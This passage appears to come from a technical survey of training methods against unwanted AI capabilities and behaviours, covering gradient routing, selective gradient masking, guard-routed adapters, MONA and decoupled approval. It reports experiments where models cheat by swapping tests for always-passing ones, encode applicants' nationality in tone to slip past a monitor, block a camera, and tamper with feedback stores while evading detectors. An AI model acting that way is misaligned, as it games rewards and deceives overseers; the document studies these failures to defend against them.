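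Suppose the designer of the automatic door fixes f to the intended rule, which opens the door when h is 1 and the doorway is clear, and trains only g on whether the door operates correctly. This rules out the rival solution in which f opened the door when h was 0. But the fixed f ignores h while the doorway is blocked, so g can send either value then. Of the 16 ways to set h from the badge and the doorway, four operate the door perfectly, and only one of those sets h to 1 exactly when the badge is valid. If the designer instead stops the gradient and trains g on records of which badges were valid, the door's score does not influence h.

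The training code guarantees which parameters a loss can change, but not what those parameters learn. *SOLO* (2026) describes *local learning*, which stops the gradient between a network's successive modules and gives each module its own output layer and loss. Each module can then update without waiting for later ones. But every loss compares a prediction with the same target, so stopping the gradients doesn't assign the modules different tasks.

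Parts that still train can also adapt quickly to a constraint imposed on them. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) studied gates that restrict which text a model's attention uses. Training 2 of the model's 28 layers closed 59% of the gap between imposing gates on a finished model and letting the model adapt to them, and training 8 closed 78%.

### Sending examples to chosen parameters

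A stopped gradient treats every training example alike. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that stops it for some examples and not others. Let a be the activity of a group of neurons and m a mask that depends on the example. The network passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

This expression equals a for any mask m, so masking doesn't change the network's output. But the expression's derivative with respect to a is m, so an example with m = 0 sends no gradient back through those neurons.

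Cloud and colleagues removed abilities from a network by adding neurons to it, routing the learning from unwanted examples to those neurons, and deleting them after training. In their first language experiment, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. The unwanted examples were the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with Anthropic, called selective gradient masking. Masking a neuron's activity also blocks the gradient on its way to earlier layers, and it leaves some of the neuron's outgoing connections free to learn from unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues therefore compute all the gradients normally and apply the mask only to the updates:

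θ_keep ← θ_keep − η · m · ∂L/∂θ_keep

θ_remove ← θ_remove − η · ∂L/∂θ_remove

For text labelled as unwanted, m is 0. The method treats three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Removable parameters while the model reads it | Parameters it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Set to zero | The rest only |

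The last row trains the model to work without the removable parameters. After training, developers set those parameters to zero permanently.

In the largest test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, then removed the parameters meant to hold biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. These parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. To measure how much the removal hurt performance, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. They compared the result with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environment articles.

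| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |
| Filtering out biology | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the computation freed by filtering was used to train them on other articles. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge and modestly reduced general knowledge. Its effect on neighbouring subjects fell between those of the two filters.

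In principle, a developer could give trusted users the model before removal and everyone else the model after it. However, stricter masking separates the subject more cleanly but makes the module learn it less well. With the strictest masking, the model before removal was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation, and after removal it was only as good as one trained with 99% less. With looser masking, these figures were 30% and 88%.

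### Examples that nobody labelled

Developers can delete any unwanted text they can label, so the argument for routing depends on what happens to the unwanted text they miss. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the removable parameters absorb it. Labelled examples first create features in those parameters. These features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error that would otherwise train the rest of the network on the subject.

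In one experiment, the researchers routed the single word "California" to one number in the internal state of a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. In the stories experiment, routing removed more than filtering did whenever some of the unwanted stories lacked labels. But routing also worsened performance on the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

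Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

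Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a weaker effect with more realistic data. They gave an 800-million-parameter model a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half the training data was labelled, the model without a subject's module predicted that subject's text about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. Part of the ability that remained without the module comes from general language skills, but the removal was still far from complete.

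The evidence about the mechanism is mixed. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new text would change each set of parameters with no mask applied. Spanish text would mostly change the removable parameters, as the absorption account predicts. But it would also change the remaining parameters almost as much as English would, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish leaked into them. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

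### How much further training restores

Shilov and colleagues also tried to restore the model's missing knowledge of biology by fine-tuning all its parameters on a mixture of biology and other text. They compared their model with the filtered models and with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to restore the ordinary model's level |
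|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so restoring the knowledge took about two thirds as much biology text as the model had first seen. The separation doesn't prevent relearning, but the model has to learn the knowledge again almost from the beginning. It relearned faster at first than a filtered model with equally good general knowledge, so a small part of the knowledge may have been easier to recover.

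Cloud and colleagues' largest test is less favourable. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part increased the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. After brief retraining on ordinary text and 20 training steps on two virology examples, the increase was 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. The remaining difference shows that the method localized some knowledge of virology, but most of the initial increase came from damage that a little training could repair.

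Results are encouraging as models scale up to a few billion parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and tried to restore the missing subjects with about half a million tokens. At every size, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and both became harder to undo as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

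Roland and colleagues' design does not strictly separate the updates. In the experiments with 800-million-parameter models, half of the labelled batches also changed the shared parameters. For comparison, they trained a shared model without the four subjects, froze it, and added a small trainable adapter for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as routing. Routing's main advantages appeared when labels were missing or when several modules had to work together.

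Developers normally follow this kind of training with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether those stages would strengthen or erode the separation. Neither group tested a frontier-sized model.

### Using a guard to choose parameters

Developers can also use a guard model's verdicts to route training updates. If the verdicts instead lower the reward, the guarded model can learn to cheat in ways the guard misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses the guard's verdict on each attempt to decide which parameters that attempt updates.

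One method freezes a language model and adds two adapters, one to keep and one to remove. Each attempt trains both adapters unless the guard flags it, in which case it trains only the removable one, with double weight. Without the doubling, flagged cheating would receive less total reinforcement than unflagged cheating, so the flag would act as a hidden penalty.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returned both its solution and the code that tested the solution. The guard could detect only one way of cheating, which was replacing the test with one that always passes.

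| Training | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged cheating | About 26%, by a method the guard cannot detect |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | About 22% |
| Routing, before removal | Up to 38% |
| Routing, after removal | 1.6% |

On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate after removal was also about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning.

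This success does not show that the removable adapter absorbs undetected cheating. The model was already earning the reward by the method the guard could detect, so it had little to gain from finding other methods, and those never became common. Undetected cheating continued throughout training in some toy tasks that Ward and colleagues gave to a 135-million-parameter model, and removing the adapter still suppressed it. But in those tasks they also trained the final version of the model with a penalty on some of its attempts. Their measurements of the updates did not clearly separate the two adapters, unlike those in the Spanish experiment.

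Another test of missing labels used supervised training. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of programming agents, half of which cheated, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating. After removal, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. Given the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without such a prompt, most methods differed little. Each method had only one training run.

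The method can fail if the model learns to cheat on every attempt, because it then produces no honest work to reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is removed. The reward is still flawed after the adapter is removed, so later training on that reward without routing could teach the remaining parameters to cheat.

### Rewarding foresight instead of later outcomes

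A training signal can also be limited in time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from later steps reinforce earlier actions, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step that earns reward in another. *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), removes this connection between later rewards and earlier actions.

For a task with two steps, write s₁ and s₂ for the situations, a₁ and a₂ for the agent's actions, and r₁ and r₂ for the rewards. If later rewards count in full, the ordinary gradient is

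E[ (r₁ + r₂) · ∂ log π(a₁ | s₁)/∂θ + r₂ · ∂ log π(a₂ | s₂)/∂θ ]

MONA deletes r₂ from the first term. r₁ includes an overseer's approval so that the agent can still learn useful preparation. This approval is a judgement of how much the action will help later, made without observing what happens. Reward targeting similarly removes a penalty from the reasoning's update.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

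Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. The data favoured Welsh applicants, and the model described one as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". It wrote that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed, which confirmed that the model was using nationality.

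Suppose a neutral summary leads to the right decision 70% of the time and a coded one 100% of the time. Neither mentions nationality, so the monitor scores them equally. Ordinary training gives the coded summary an extra 0.3 of reward on average, while MONA gives it nothing extra. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without information about nationality, losing only the performance that depended on the hidden code.

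In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which made its programs look good. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests.

MONA would lose more performance where a surprising strategy is also a good one. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

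The approval must also be independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a frozen decision model and checking whether the decision was right. The writer again learned to convey nationality through tone. The frozen model couldn't learn a code, but it already reacted to tone, and the writer exploited that.

MONA does not address tricks that need only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. It also removes only the incentive for longer tricks, so an agent might still stumble on one or already tend to use one. Farquhar and colleagues did not test whether the good behaviour lasts when developers return to ordinary reinforcement learning, which would put r₂ back into the first term and restore the incentive to prepare tricks.

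Evidence about longer tasks comes from a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in this world and began testing learned approval. MONA remains largely untested in long tasks with large language models.

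### Asking about an action the agent did not take

MONA's agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), an earlier DeepMind paper, addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. Like MONA, its method uses approval and optimizes one step at a time.

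In each situation s, the agent draws an action a to carry out and, independently, an action k to ask about. Only the second action enters the update:

θ ← θ + η · (δ(s, k) + c) · ∂ log π(k | s)/∂θ

Here δ is the overseer's true approval and c is any distortion caused by what the agent did. For example, suppose the agent can press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating is recorded. If the overseer rates the action the agent took, training gives the button an extra 10. If k is independent of a, the extra 10 is just as likely to accompany any other question. Its average effect is

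E[c] · E[∂ log π(k | s)/∂θ] = 0

because the probabilities of all the possible questions add up to 1, so raising some must lower others.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples and could move the blocks that stored their feedback.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
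| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval accounts for most of the improvement. Independent questions reduced tampering to the level of an agent with secure feedback. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

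The proof requires the distortion to be the same whichever action the agent asks about, so it would not cover an agent that persuades its overseer to overrate one particular action. The approval in these experiments was also unusually good, because it came from a network trained on the true reward. Uesato and colleagues did not test inaccurate approval. They also did not test later training on an ordinary reward, which would restore the incentive to tamper.
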